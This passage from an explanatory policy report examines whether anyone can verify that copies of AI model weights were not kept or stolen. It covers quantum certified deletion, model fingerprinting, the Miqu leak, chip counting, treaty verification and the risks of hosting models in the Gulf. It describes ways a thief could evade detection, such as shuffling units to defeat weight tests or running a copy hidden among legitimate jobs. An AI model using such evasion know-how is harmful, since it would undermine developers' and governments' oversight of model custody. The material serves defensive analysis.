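| 4 | Upright | 0 | Random | Hides the message |
| 5 | Upright | 0 | Random | Hides the message |
| 6 | Diagonal | 0 | 0 | Check |

The sender wants to send the bit 0. Because an odd number of the upright bits are 1, the sender flips the message to 1 and sends it with the qubits. If the number were even, the message would stay 0. A holder who later gets the key can measure qubits 1, 4 and 5 with an upright detector, find an odd number of 1s, and flip the message back to 0.

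To delete the message, the holder measures all six qubits with a diagonal detector and reports the results, which serve as the certificate. The sender checks the results for qubits 2, 3 and 6. If those results are right, the holder almost certainly measured the other qubits the same way, which destroyed the bits on them. Learning the key afterward doesn't help, because the holder can no longer find out whether the sender flipped the message.

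A holder who wants to cheat doesn't know which qubits are checks. Suppose it measures every qubit with an upright detector to keep the message, and reports those results. Each qubit has a 50% chance of being a check, and the result for a check is wrong half the time, so the holder avoids detection on each qubit with probability 3/4. With 100 qubits, it passes with probability $0.75^{100}$, or about three in ten trillion.

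The full scheme adds an ordinary random key and mixes the upright bits together with a hash function, so that saving a few of them is no use. Broadbent and Islam prove that no other way of cheating works either. Leaving out a small allowance for error, their proof rests on the relation

$$H_{\min}(X \mid E) + H_{\max}(Z \mid Z') \geq n.$$

The first term measures how uncertain the upright results $X$ remain to anyone who has whatever else the holder kept, $E$. The second measures how uncertain the diagonal results $Z$ remain given the certificate $Z'$. If the certificate is accurate, the second term is small, so for $n$ qubits the first must be close to $n$, which means that the holder has lost the upright bits.

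The copy-then-comply argument does not apply here. Trying to copy the qubits disturbs them, so the dishonest holder can no longer produce a certificate that passes.

### Why it does not help once the model has run

The holder must delete the message before getting the key. Broadbent and Islam point out that a holder with both the key and the qubits could read the message and still produce a convincing certificate. In the six-qubit example, the key identifies which qubits are upright. The holder could measure those with an upright detector, write down the message, then measure the others with a diagonal detector and report the right results. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) also warns that a dishonest receiver can steal the secret and then issue a valid certificate.

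A host that runs a model has the readable weights as ordinary bits, so it could copy them to a drive and then delete the quantum ciphertext as agreed. The deletion certificate would be genuine, but it would not show whether the host had kept a copy.

The scheme could still be useful for encrypted weights that the host stores but never runs, such as a backup or a model awaiting permission to start. With the strongest forms of certified deletion, a claim of *no usable copy* would hold permanently from the day of deletion, because even unlimited computing power could not recover the weights afterward.

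The practical obstacle is the number of qubits required. According to *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the number of qubits per message bit in earlier schemes with this lasting protection grew in proportion to the security level, unless the schemes relied on idealized assumptions or weaker definitions. At 128 qubits per bit, a 1 TB file would need about $10^{15}$ qubits. The paper's own construction needs close to one qubit per bit for long messages, but the file would still need about eight trillion qubits, and the host would have to keep them intact until it deleted or decrypted them.

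*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a way for an owner to upload data using only ordinary, non-quantum communication. The data stays hidden even if the key leaks after deletion. Protection against unlimited computing power is probably impossible, though, because the ordinary messages exchanged during the upload determine the quantum state, and the host can keep a record of them forever.

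### Leasing a key or a whole program

A developer would like a host to use a model for a year and then prove that it can no longer use it. Quantum cryptographers have studied a related problem called secure key leasing. According to *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025), key leasing takes away the ability to compute something, while certified deletion takes away access to data.

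Xu and Takeuchi (2026), in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, describe how to lease a decryption key. The owner makes two keys for each part of a message, and senders encrypt that part with both. The holder receives many qubit states, some containing one of the two keys and others containing a quantum combination of both. Both keys give the same answer, so the holder can decrypt without learning which one it used, which leaves the combination undisturbed. To give up the lease, the holder measures the states in the diagonal basis, which destroys the keys, and the owner checks the results for the states that combined both. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026) also constructs leased keys that remain usable after decrypting any message.

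Xu and Takeuchi say that errors in quantum devices have kept earlier leasing schemes from being practical. An honest holder with slightly faulty qubits would fail a final check that allowed no errors, so the owner has to accept some wrong answers. But if the owner accepts too many, a cheat can keep part of the key and guess the corresponding part of the certificate. In a badly designed scheme that repeats the same message bit in every part, the kept part of the key would be enough to read all future messages. Xu and Takeuchi calculate how many errors the owner can safely allow, and present their July 2026 scheme, which is still theoretical, as the first to tolerate errors.

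Leasing the decryption key for a model would protect only weights that the host had not yet decrypted, because the host could decrypt the file once, save the result, and then honestly return the key. To prevent this, the developer would have to lease the model itself. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025) describes secure software leasing, a method from 2021 for encoding an ordinary program in a quantum state. Copy protection is more ambitious, since it aims to stop the holder from making a second working copy even if the holder never agrees to return the first.

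The host would then have to run the model on a quantum computer, and a quantum computer that can handle a terabyte-sized program is nowhere near practical. Another option is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) discusses versions with certified deletion, and Chung and colleagues make this kind of encryption, among others, more efficient. In principle, a host could use it to run a model without ever seeing the weights and later prove that it had deleted them. But the host would again need a quantum computer, and running an encrypted model takes even more computation.

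## Looking for a stolen model in use

A copy of model weights on a drive in a drawer gives off no signal. But to benefit from the copy, the holder has to run it, which takes chips and electricity and produces answers that other people may see. An inspector who can't find the drive could look for these signs of use instead. This works fairly well if the thief sells access to the model, but badly if the thief uses it in private.

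### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer can use a watermark or a fingerprint to recognize its model when someone else is running it. A watermark is a signal the developer adds deliberately, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. A fingerprint is a set of unintended quirks the model picked up in training. The developer has to add a watermark before the theft, but can take a fingerprint afterward from its own copy of the model.

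A single watermark shared by every copy identifies only the company that made the model. Oesch and colleagues point out that the developer has to mark each copy differently to trace a leak. That would suit weights sent to several hosts abroad, but the marks must survive further training, and hosts that compare their copies might find them. A mark also doesn't show who leaked the copy, since the host it was sent to can say that somebody stole it.

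*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that watermarks can slightly lower a model's quality and that fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken them. It proposes a test for image generators that leaves the model unchanged. The owner keeps some of the training images secret, 5,000 out of 50,000 in one experiment, so a thief doesn't know which images to make the model forget. A model reconstructs images it trained on more accurately than new ones, so a suspect model that does unusually well on the secret images was probably built from the owner's weights. However, the test requires full access to the suspect model, which a thief is unlikely to give.

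### Forty wrong answers

More often, the developer can only send questions to the suspect model and read the answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test for this situation that looks for shared mistakes, as a teacher might to catch pupils copying. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use shared variations to work out which scribe copied from which text.

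The tester starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and puts each one to the original model several times, with the options in a different order each time. The tester discards the questions that the model gets right, because any good model would get many of them right too. From the rest, the tester keeps those on which the original picks the same wrong option in most of the orders and an unrelated model usually doesn't. The tester ranks these by how confident the original was and how rare the mistake is, and the top 40 make up the fingerprint.

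The tester then puts these 40 questions to the suspect, each in four orders, and computes

$$A = \frac{\text{answers that repeat the original's mistake}}{160}.$$

A high $A$ suggests that the suspect derives from the original. In one illustration, the original was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A version of it trained to follow instructions gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on only 10. With 40 questions chosen at random, the two models matched the original on 32 and 21, so most of the test's ability to tell them apart comes from choosing the questions well.

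Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 56 public models in seven groups, each containing an original and versions that other people had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. Of the 770 pairs compared, 98 were related. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the test caught 87.8% of the related pairs (86 of 98). The best of four older methods caught 19.4%. Changing the suspect model's setup, for instance by telling it to play a role or letting it look things up, did not help to hide it, and the test caught 93.5% of a separate set of such cases.

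Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does little to hide a stolen model. Deliberate evasion might work better, but nobody tried it in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who knew which public questions the tester drew on could change the model's answers to them, though the tester could respond by writing secret questions. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. A frontier model makes fewer mistakes on exams like this, so the tester would probably need harder ones.

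Error rates also depend heavily on how the experimenters set up the comparison. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), Li, Zeng and colleagues reran a 2025 test by Nikolic and colleagues on a different collection of models. The test found 146 of 160 derived models and raised one false alarm in 2,400. The same test did no better than 19.4% in the Stemma experiments, where the original often received plain text and the suspect received the same questions formatted as a chat. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text for both, it did much better, and by one overall measure it beat their own test. An inspector should therefore be wary of applying a published detection probability to a suspect that runs under other conditions.

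Even a 1% rate of false alarms is a problem in a wide search. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 online AI services run a stolen model. The test would catch about nine of them but also flag about 100 services that don't, so a flagged service would have only an 8% chance of running a stolen model. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should rely on their test alone to accuse anyone. It is more useful when there is already a reason to suspect a particular service.

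Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, can also explain some resemblance without any theft of weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies say that six Chinese companies did this on a large scale to models including Claude and GPT. A distilled model might repeat some of the original's mistakes. The Stemma benchmark includes distilled models, but their names suggest that most started from the original's weights and learned from some other model's answers. It is therefore unclear how often the test would flag a model that had only imitated the original.

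### Comparing the weights

Someone who has both sets of weights can test more reliably whether one model was derived from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that each layer of a model consists of many small units, which can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the model's behavior. If two developers start training from separate random numbers, there is no reason for the 17th unit in one model to resemble the 17th in the other, but a model derived from another inherits the order of its units along with the weights.

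The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the tester can calculate the exact probability of getting a match this good by chance. Among 210 pairs of models, the test identified all 69 that were related. It worked even on a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion words and word fragments, more than a third as much as in its original training.

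A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised another test that first matches up the units by how they respond to the same inputs. It still works after shuffling, and even after whole layers are retrained, but it no longer gives an exact probability. Both tests treat a distilled model as independent because its training started from its own random numbers, so they can distinguish a stolen file from an imitation.

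Even if two models are related, both could descend from a third, or the supposed original could be the copy. Li and colleagues address this by adding another model from the same family to the comparison. Measured from the original, its fine-tuned versions usually lie in unrelated directions, but measured from one of those versions, the original and the other versions all lie in roughly the same direction. Using this difference, they correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-and-child comparisons.

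Testing whether a model is stolen requires access to its outputs or its weights. A government that runs a stolen model on its own closed network provides neither, and if an inspector demanded to see its models, it could show only the others. Oesch and colleagues list watermarks and fingerprints as useful after disclosure, but note that these don't prevent private use of a stolen model.

### The leak of Miqu

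On about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The same day, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people soon noticed that the model was very good, coming close on one benchmark to GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and that it expected prompts in the format used by Mistral, a French AI company. Some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized." Quantizing a model shrinks it by storing each weight in fewer bits.

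They were right. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote a few days later that the leaker was an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers." The company had built the model on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and hurriedly given it to a few customers. Mensch said the leaked version carried a watermark, though VentureBeat doesn't report that anyone used it to find the employee. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution," but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

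Zhu and colleagues later ran their test on the posted weights and confirmed that Miqu derived from Llama 2. The result agreed with Mensch's account, but the test could not have shown that the model was Mistral's, because anybody could have built on Llama 2. People outside the company relied on the prompt format, and then on Mensch's word, to link the model to Mistral.

The customer, like a host, had a readable copy of the weights on its own machines, and one employee was able to leak it. The leak was discovered because the employee posted the copy publicly. Had the same person taken the file home and used it quietly, there would have been no prompt format to recognize and no weights to compare. The known leaks of model weights are therefore a biased sample, because they leave out any copies that people have kept to themselves.

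### A few dozen chips

Secret use of a model leaves physical traces even if no outsider sees its answers, because the chips take up space and draw power. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. At around a kilowatt per chip, training would draw between 10 and 100 megawatts. A site of that size needs its own arrangements with the power company and is hard to hide from satellites. The 32 accelerators in the earlier Kimi K3 example would draw about 32 kilowatts, which a mid-sized office building could probably supply without anyone noticing.

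Counting chips has the same weakness. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for 99.9% of them. The missing 100 chips are 1% of what even the smaller training run would need, so the inspectors can be fairly sure that nobody is using them to train a frontier model. But those 100 chips could run three copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. A small enough gap in the material balance for uranium is reassuring because a bomb needs a minimum amount, but running a stolen model takes so few chips that hardly any realistic count could rule it out.

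Some proposed controls would permit the use a thief wants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Data could move quickly within a group, but the link to the outside would carry only enough for the text that users send and receive. Large training runs need much more traffic between groups, so the limit would prevent them while letting a data center keep serving customers. However, a host could also run a stolen model inside one such group without coming near the limit.

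The host may not need hidden chips, because it could run the stolen model in its declared data center, among thousands of legitimate jobs. Cankaya's design, in which inspectors repeat a random sample of the work, might catch this if it covered the whole site, but few hosts have agreed to anything like that. While a hosting contract lasts, the host is supposed to be running the model, so an outsider who detects it in use learns nothing about whether an extra copy exists.

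People may be a better source of evidence than chips. One or two technicians can copy a file and hide it, but using it for an intelligence agency's work involves many more people. If each person who knows the secret has an independent 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will reveal it that year is about 4% with two people and 64% with fifty. However, the agency can limit how many people know by giving most staff a chat window without telling them which model is behind it.

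### Four views on verifying AI agreements

Researchers who study possible treaties on AI seem to disagree about how much anyone can verify. Barnett writes that "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem." He is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe or help to build others that could. Training leaves many copies behind, and the developer could extract the weights from supposedly secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. A country that trained such a model and then deleted every copy might be unable to convince anyone that it had. Other countries would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, including small ones, and someone might still have taken a copy before the monitoring began. Barnett concludes that governments would find it far cheaper to prevent the training of such models.

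Scher and Thiergart start from a similar difficulty, which is that inspectors have to know where all the copies of a model are to monitor how people use it. One approach they consider promising is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center, and to monitor that data center closely. They also observe that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors can use such access to find out where chips are today, but for weights, the access has to begin before the file arrives.

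Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Any one of these could in principle be enough to verify compliance, so a country that cheated would have to evade all six. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but the technical ones need much more research before they could stop a determined state.

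*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after a few years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that militaries will insist on secrecy.

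These views are compatible because each concerns verifying something different. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller ones. A stolen model on 32 chips is outside that scope. Harack and colleagues discuss giving another country a finished model, but they put this in a separate category with other transfers of resources, where they expect better verification to help only a little and the sender has to decide whether it can tolerate the risk of misuse. Barnett is pessimistic about verifying that *no copy exists*, but his own plan for restraining AI relies on monitoring chips in large data centers, much as the optimists propose. Scher and Thiergart's confined weights would support a claim of *no opportunity*. The authors also overlap, since Scher contributed to the Oxford report and Miles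 Brundage contributed to both that report and the paper by Baker and colleagues.

Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who defended a missile treaty in 1988 by saying that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He thought the treaty's checks were good enough. That was a sensible standard for missiles, since a country that hides three out of several hundred gains only those three. The standard is much harder to meet for model weights than for missiles or chips, because a country that hides one copy of a model has the whole model and can make as many more copies as it likes.

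Barnett's remedy still conflicts with Scher and Thiergart's. Which is better depends on how likely the security is to hold from the first day and how bad a single failure would be. If one escaped copy could cause a catastrophe, Barnett has the stronger case, because a thief needs only a few minutes on any day when security fails. If theft would mainly cost the developer money, confinement is a reasonable risk, and giving up the model to protect it would make little sense.

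Barnett's remedy may also become harder to apply. He cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 GPUs now would need about 120 in four years, if it took the same amount of time. Training would then be almost as easy to hide as running a stolen copy is today. Barnett therefore also wants limits on research that reduces the computation needed.

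### A year without a sign

Suppose a developer suspects that a former host kept a copy, and a year passes in which nobody sees the model in use. The formula for inspections applies here too, with $d$ as the chance that an existing copy would have been discovered during the year. If each year gives an independent chance of discovery, each year without a discovery multiplies the odds that a copy exists by another $1-d$.

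The table uses invented values of $d$ for a holder that would sell access to the model and one that would hide it. In the last row, the developer doesn't know which kind it is dealing with and considers them equally likely.

| What the holder would do with a copy | $d$ per year | Chance of a copy at the start | After 1 silent year | After 10 silent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access openly | 90% | 10% | 1.1% | Practically zero |
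| Use it in secret | 1% | 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Either, with equal probability | 90% or 1% | 10% | 5.7% | 4.8% |

If a thief sells access to a stolen model, the developer can pose as a customer and put its 40 questions to the model, so a year without finding a copy is about as informative as an excellent inspection. But the developer learns almost nothing from even ten years without finding a copy if the thief keeps it hidden.

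In the mixed case, the first year cuts the risk by almost half, and the next nine years barely change it. After the first year, about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the holder that would use its copy in secret. This is reassuring for a developer worried about lost sales, but not for a government worried about another state's intelligence service.

The formula also overstates how much a lack of signs shows, because it assumes that a copy is in use and could be discovered in any year. A state might store the weights and not use them until it needs them, for example in a war or after the developer cuts off its access. Until then $d$ is close to zero, and each further year of *no sign found* adds almost no evidence that no copy exists.

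## Hosting frontier models in the Gulf states

Neither an inspection nor years without signs of a copy can prove that a host kept no copy of a model's weights, so a developer that wants to run a model abroad has to address most of the risk before sending the weights. The largest such decision concerns the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Iran attacked in 2026 and where a local company and several American ones are building a huge AI campus.

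### A campus near an air base

In May 2025, President Trump watched Emirati leaders in Abu Dhabi unveil plans for AI data centers that would draw 5 gigawatts. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the consortium behind the first phase, a 1-gigawatt data center, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* named the first phase and listed Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the other partners. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI expects the first phase to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion, and thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

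On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Brookings paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists structural damage, power cuts, and flooding from the fire suppression systems. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

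The same report, from September 11, says that the UAE is redesigning the project and will probably build a network of data centers across the country, some underground, with air defenses, instead of one campus of 10 square miles. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase should go ahead with some added protection, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

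OpenAI's commitment is less clear. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had still not signed a lease and that its deal to become the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the capacity appeared to have stalled (excerpted on a web forum by BenLurkin, 2026, *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*). But OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress on the infrastructure, and by November it had signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). On December 8, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, were complete. The buildings still need a tenant, so OpenAI may have time to decide what to put in them.

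### Which weights would be there

OpenAI's announcement did not say which models it would store in Abu Dhabi. It promised that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, but that doesn't show that the weights would be stored there, because people can use ChatGPT without having the weights nearby. But OpenAI also said that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. A data center can do that only if it holds models that those people want to use, so the site would probably hold the weights of current commercial models. If OpenAI also trained models there, the site would hold the weights of unreleased models too.

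An inspector looking for one unauthorized copy would have to tell it apart from a large number of legitimate ones. At about a kilowatt per chip and 32 chips per copy, 200 megawatts could run some 6,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at once.

Brookings observes that answering users' questions is sensitive to delay, which gives companies a reason to do it close to the users, while training can happen almost anywhere. For a chatbot, the delay from distance is small compared with the several seconds it takes to write a reply. Light in optical fiber needs roughly 55 milliseconds to cover the approximately 11,000 kilometers between Abu Dhabi and Virginia, so a round trip adds at least a little over a tenth of a second. Companies have a stronger reason to host voice assistants locally.

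The stronger reason to build in the Gulf is electricity. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, cited an estimate that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generating capacity was likely to grow by only 30. Gulf states can build power plants quickly and have money to invest. This argument applies to training models at least as much as to running them. Training exposes the most valuable weights, those of unreleased models.

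### American rules on exporting weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department created an export control for model weights, classified as 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argues that sending an advanced model outside the United States raises the risk of theft, even if the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally. It also accepts that American companies may need to store models abroad to serve customers well, and the rule was meant to let them do so "only under stringent security conditions."

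The control covers the unpublished weights of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A company needs a license to send them to any country, unless an exception applies. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, officials would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, including Japan and Germany, and presume denial for all other countries. The UAE was not among the 18. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2025), explained that the storage conditions applied to destinations with a heightened risk of diversion, and that some exceptions depended on security measures.

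It made sense for the AI Diffusion Rule to focus on conditions that would apply before model weights left the United States. But companies never had to comply, because on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes the formal steps to remove it, although many people have since described it as repealed. One version of the department's announcement said that it had "announced" a rescission, and the other said that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told the auditors that the second was correct. It had sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review on February 26, 2026,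 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

As of the auditors' decision on May 12, 2026, a developer that sent controlled weights to Abu Dhabi without a license would have broken a rule that nobody was enforcing. A cautious company might still want a license or written assurance, since the rule still exists and officials could presumably start enforcing it. In the meantime, the US government's practical influence comes mainly from its control over chips. Epoch AI refers to reported agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Because the government approves chips yearly, it could stop approving them.

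### Whether theft is easier abroad

Before the campus existed, Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at the think tank RAND, told Transformer that developers who build abroad should expect protecting their weights to be "significantly harder." Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project agreed that theft would be a lot easier for China, partly because American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in another country. He added that China might not need to steal anything, because a host could rent it computing power or train models for it.

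These are expert judgments that nobody can check against a count of thefts, because the thefts that matter most are the ones nobody has discovered. They are still plausible. In Abu Dhabi, the likely owner of the chips is a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company could therefore hardly refuse if the state asked it to copy a model, and an Emirati investigation of the company would have an obvious conflict of interest, though this doesn't mean that he would order anyone to make a copy.

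The opposing view is that good technology and firm conditions can make a foreign site safe enough. The January 2025 rule rested on this idea, and so does the marketing of confidential computing. Tim Fist, who studied the shortage of power for AI at the Institute for Progress, told Transformer that the United States could offer chips in exchange for security commitments. The UAE has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China. A Gulf state that can't buy American technology may turn to Chinese suppliers, and American companies would lose access to its electricity.

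The technology is weaker than this view requires, at least while a model is running, because a host with physical access can defeat the present protections cheaply. A contract clause that forbids copying is hard to enforce because the developer would have to prove that a copy exists, as with Wen Ho Lee's plea agreement. A clause about custody is much easier to enforce because the developer can see whether a camera went dark, a seal broke or a technician entered without an escort. The contract could set penalties for those events whether or not anybody copied anything. The most useful terms would let the developer withdraw its keys immediately after any gap in custody of a few minutes, without accusing the host of theft.

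In 2024, RAND published five security levels for model weights, which are commonly used to describe how much protection a site needs. The first level is meant to stop amateurs, the second professional hackers who take an easy opportunity, the third organized criminals and insiders, and the fourth ordinary operations by leading intelligence services. The fifth is meant to withstand those services' top-priority operations, which RAND thought was beyond what companies could then achieve. Reaching a level on paper doesn't guarantee protection against the host. RAND recommended confidential computing before researchers showed in 2025 that it can be broken with little equipment. A host state also has physical access from the start, which most attackers have to work for.

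Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It considers theft, the host's legal powers to demand data, the leverage a host gains once expensive infrastructure depends on it, and physical attack. It notes that no agreement with the host can guarantee a building's physical safety. The risks also depend on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site. The August 2026 paper opened a nine-month research project and does not yet answer these questions. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has an interest in the result. Asking which assets can go where is still the right approach for weights, because a developer can choose what to send even after someone else has chosen the country.

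### The price of a five-year risk

Suppose a developer is considering a five-year contract. Let $q$ be the yearly chance that somebody copies the weights at the site without anyone noticing, $L$ the loss if that happens, and $V$ what the developer gains by hosting there instead of taking its best alternative. If the years are independent, hosting for $n$ years is worthwhile when

$$V > L\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^n\bigr].$$

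The inputs in this example are invented. If the chance that someone copies the weights is $q = 3\%$ a year, the chance over five years is $1 - 0.97^5$, or 14%. If a copy would cost the developer $10 billion, hosting has to be worth more than $1.4 billion.

| Yearly chance of an undetected copy | Chance over five years | Hosting must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | $0.5 billion |
| 3% | 14.1% | $1.4 billion |
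| 10% | 41.0% | $4.1 billion |

Nobody knows $q$, and experience will not reveal it. Five years of hosting abroad without hearing of a theft would be about as likely if $q$ were 10% as if it were 1%, because the formula concerns copying that goes unnoticed. It is easier for a developer to judge whether $q$ is likely to be above or below the break-even value, which is about 7% if hosting is worth $3 billion.

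The assumption that years are independent fits risks that recur, such as a foreign service recruiting a technician, a change in the host's alliances or an attack on the building. It doesn't fit a host that intends from the start to take the weights, because that host will copy them in the first week. Shortening the contract from five years to one would cut the risk from 14% to 3% if all of it were recurring, but wouldn't reduce it if all of it came from hosts that planned to take the weights.

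The developer's loss may also be much smaller than everyone else's. If a government put the harm from a rival state obtaining the model at $100 billion, hosting would have to be worth $14 billion to the country. A developer that expects to gain $3 billion would want to go ahead, and its government would want to stop it, even though both used the same $q$ and calculated correctly. This is the best argument for requiring a license, and it holds even if the developer is careful and honest.

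### What inspection is worth

Inspection can improve these figures, mostly by affecting what people do before and during the contract. If guards, cameras and surprise visits lower $q$ from 3% to 1%, the expected loss over five years falls from $1.4 billion to $0.5 billion. The developer could spend up to $185 million a year on such measures before they cost more than they save.

Part of this benefit is deterrence. Suppose a copy is worth $2 billion to the host, and getting caught would cost it $30 billion, roughly the price of Stargate UAE, because the United States would stop supplying chips and the campus would stand idle. The host would then expect to lose money by copying if the chance of discovery exceeded about 7%, so an inspection regime with a 10% chance of discovering the copy would be enough to deter the host.

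A final inspection with the same 10% chance of finding a copy, if one exists, gives the developer almost no information. If the estimated chance of a copy was 14.1% and the inspection finds nothing, the estimate falls to 12.9%. Such weak inspections can still be well worth keeping because the host fears them, even though a clean report should not make the developer feel much safer.

The threat of cutting off chip supplies deters only those who would be hurt by losing them. A Chinese agent who bribes a technician in Abu Dhabi doesn't care whether the UAE gets its chips next year, although the threat gives the UAE a strong reason to catch him. The threat also weakens if relations break down, because a host that already expects to lose its chip supply risks little by copying a model. A copy would also be most useful to the host at that point.

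Inspectors can also make copying slower and more expensive. One method against network theft is to cap the data that leaves the site, though a cap can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. At 1 MB a second, sending out a terabyte takes more than 11 days, which is a long time to go unnoticed. But a site that serves many people needs a higher cap. If each reply streams at 300 bytes a second, a million simultaneous users need 300 MB a second, and at that rate a terabyte takes less than an hour. The cap would therefore work well for a small deployment for government offices and badly for one meant to reach half the world's population.

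### Sending an older model

The loss from a copy falls as better models appear, but how much this helps depends on which models the developer sends. The table assumes that a copied model costs its developer $10 billion if it is new, and that this loss halves with each year of the model's age. These figures are also invented. The yearly chance of theft is still 3%, and the table counts only the first theft.

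| What the host has during the five years | Loss if someone copies it | Hosting must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Always the newest model | $10 billion throughout | $1.41 billion |
| Always a model one year behind | $5 billion throughout | $0.71 billion |
| Always a model two years behind | $2.5 billion throughout | $0.35 billion |
| One model, new on delivery and never replaced | $10 billion, halving each year | $0.57 billion |
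| A model whose weights are already public | Nothing | Nothing |

A customer who has paid for a gigawatt of computing will probably expect regular updates, so the first row is the usual case unless the contract says otherwise. Keeping the local model a year behind the newest one halves the risk at once and needs no new technology, but customers may go elsewhere for the newest model. The developer could partly offset this by answering the most demanding questions from a data center in its home country, which would add one or two tenths of a second of delay, and using the local model for everything else.

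Halving each year may be too cautious for commercial losses. Even the slowest estimate Barnett cites has the computation needed to match a given model falling threefold a year. But the table would be too optimistic for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because its age doesn't make it less dangerous. If $2 billion of the original $10 billion loss is lasting harm of this kind, the fourth row rises from $0.57 billion to $0.74 billion, and lasting harm makes up over a third of the remaining risk, compared with a fifth of the original loss. Waiting two years before sending such a model abroad helps little unless defenses have improved in the meantime.

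This gives a fairly clear order of preference. Published weights can go anywhere. Older commercial models are reasonable candidates for a foreign site with good custody, but hosting the newest ones there requires a large benefit. Training frontier models there is the hardest to justify, because training leaves checkpoints throughout the storage system and the product is at its most valuable. A model whose escape could cause a catastrophe shouldn't be hosted there, because no plausible $V$ would outweigh the loss and the calculation would depend on a value of $q$ that nobody can measure.

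### Who can turn the model off

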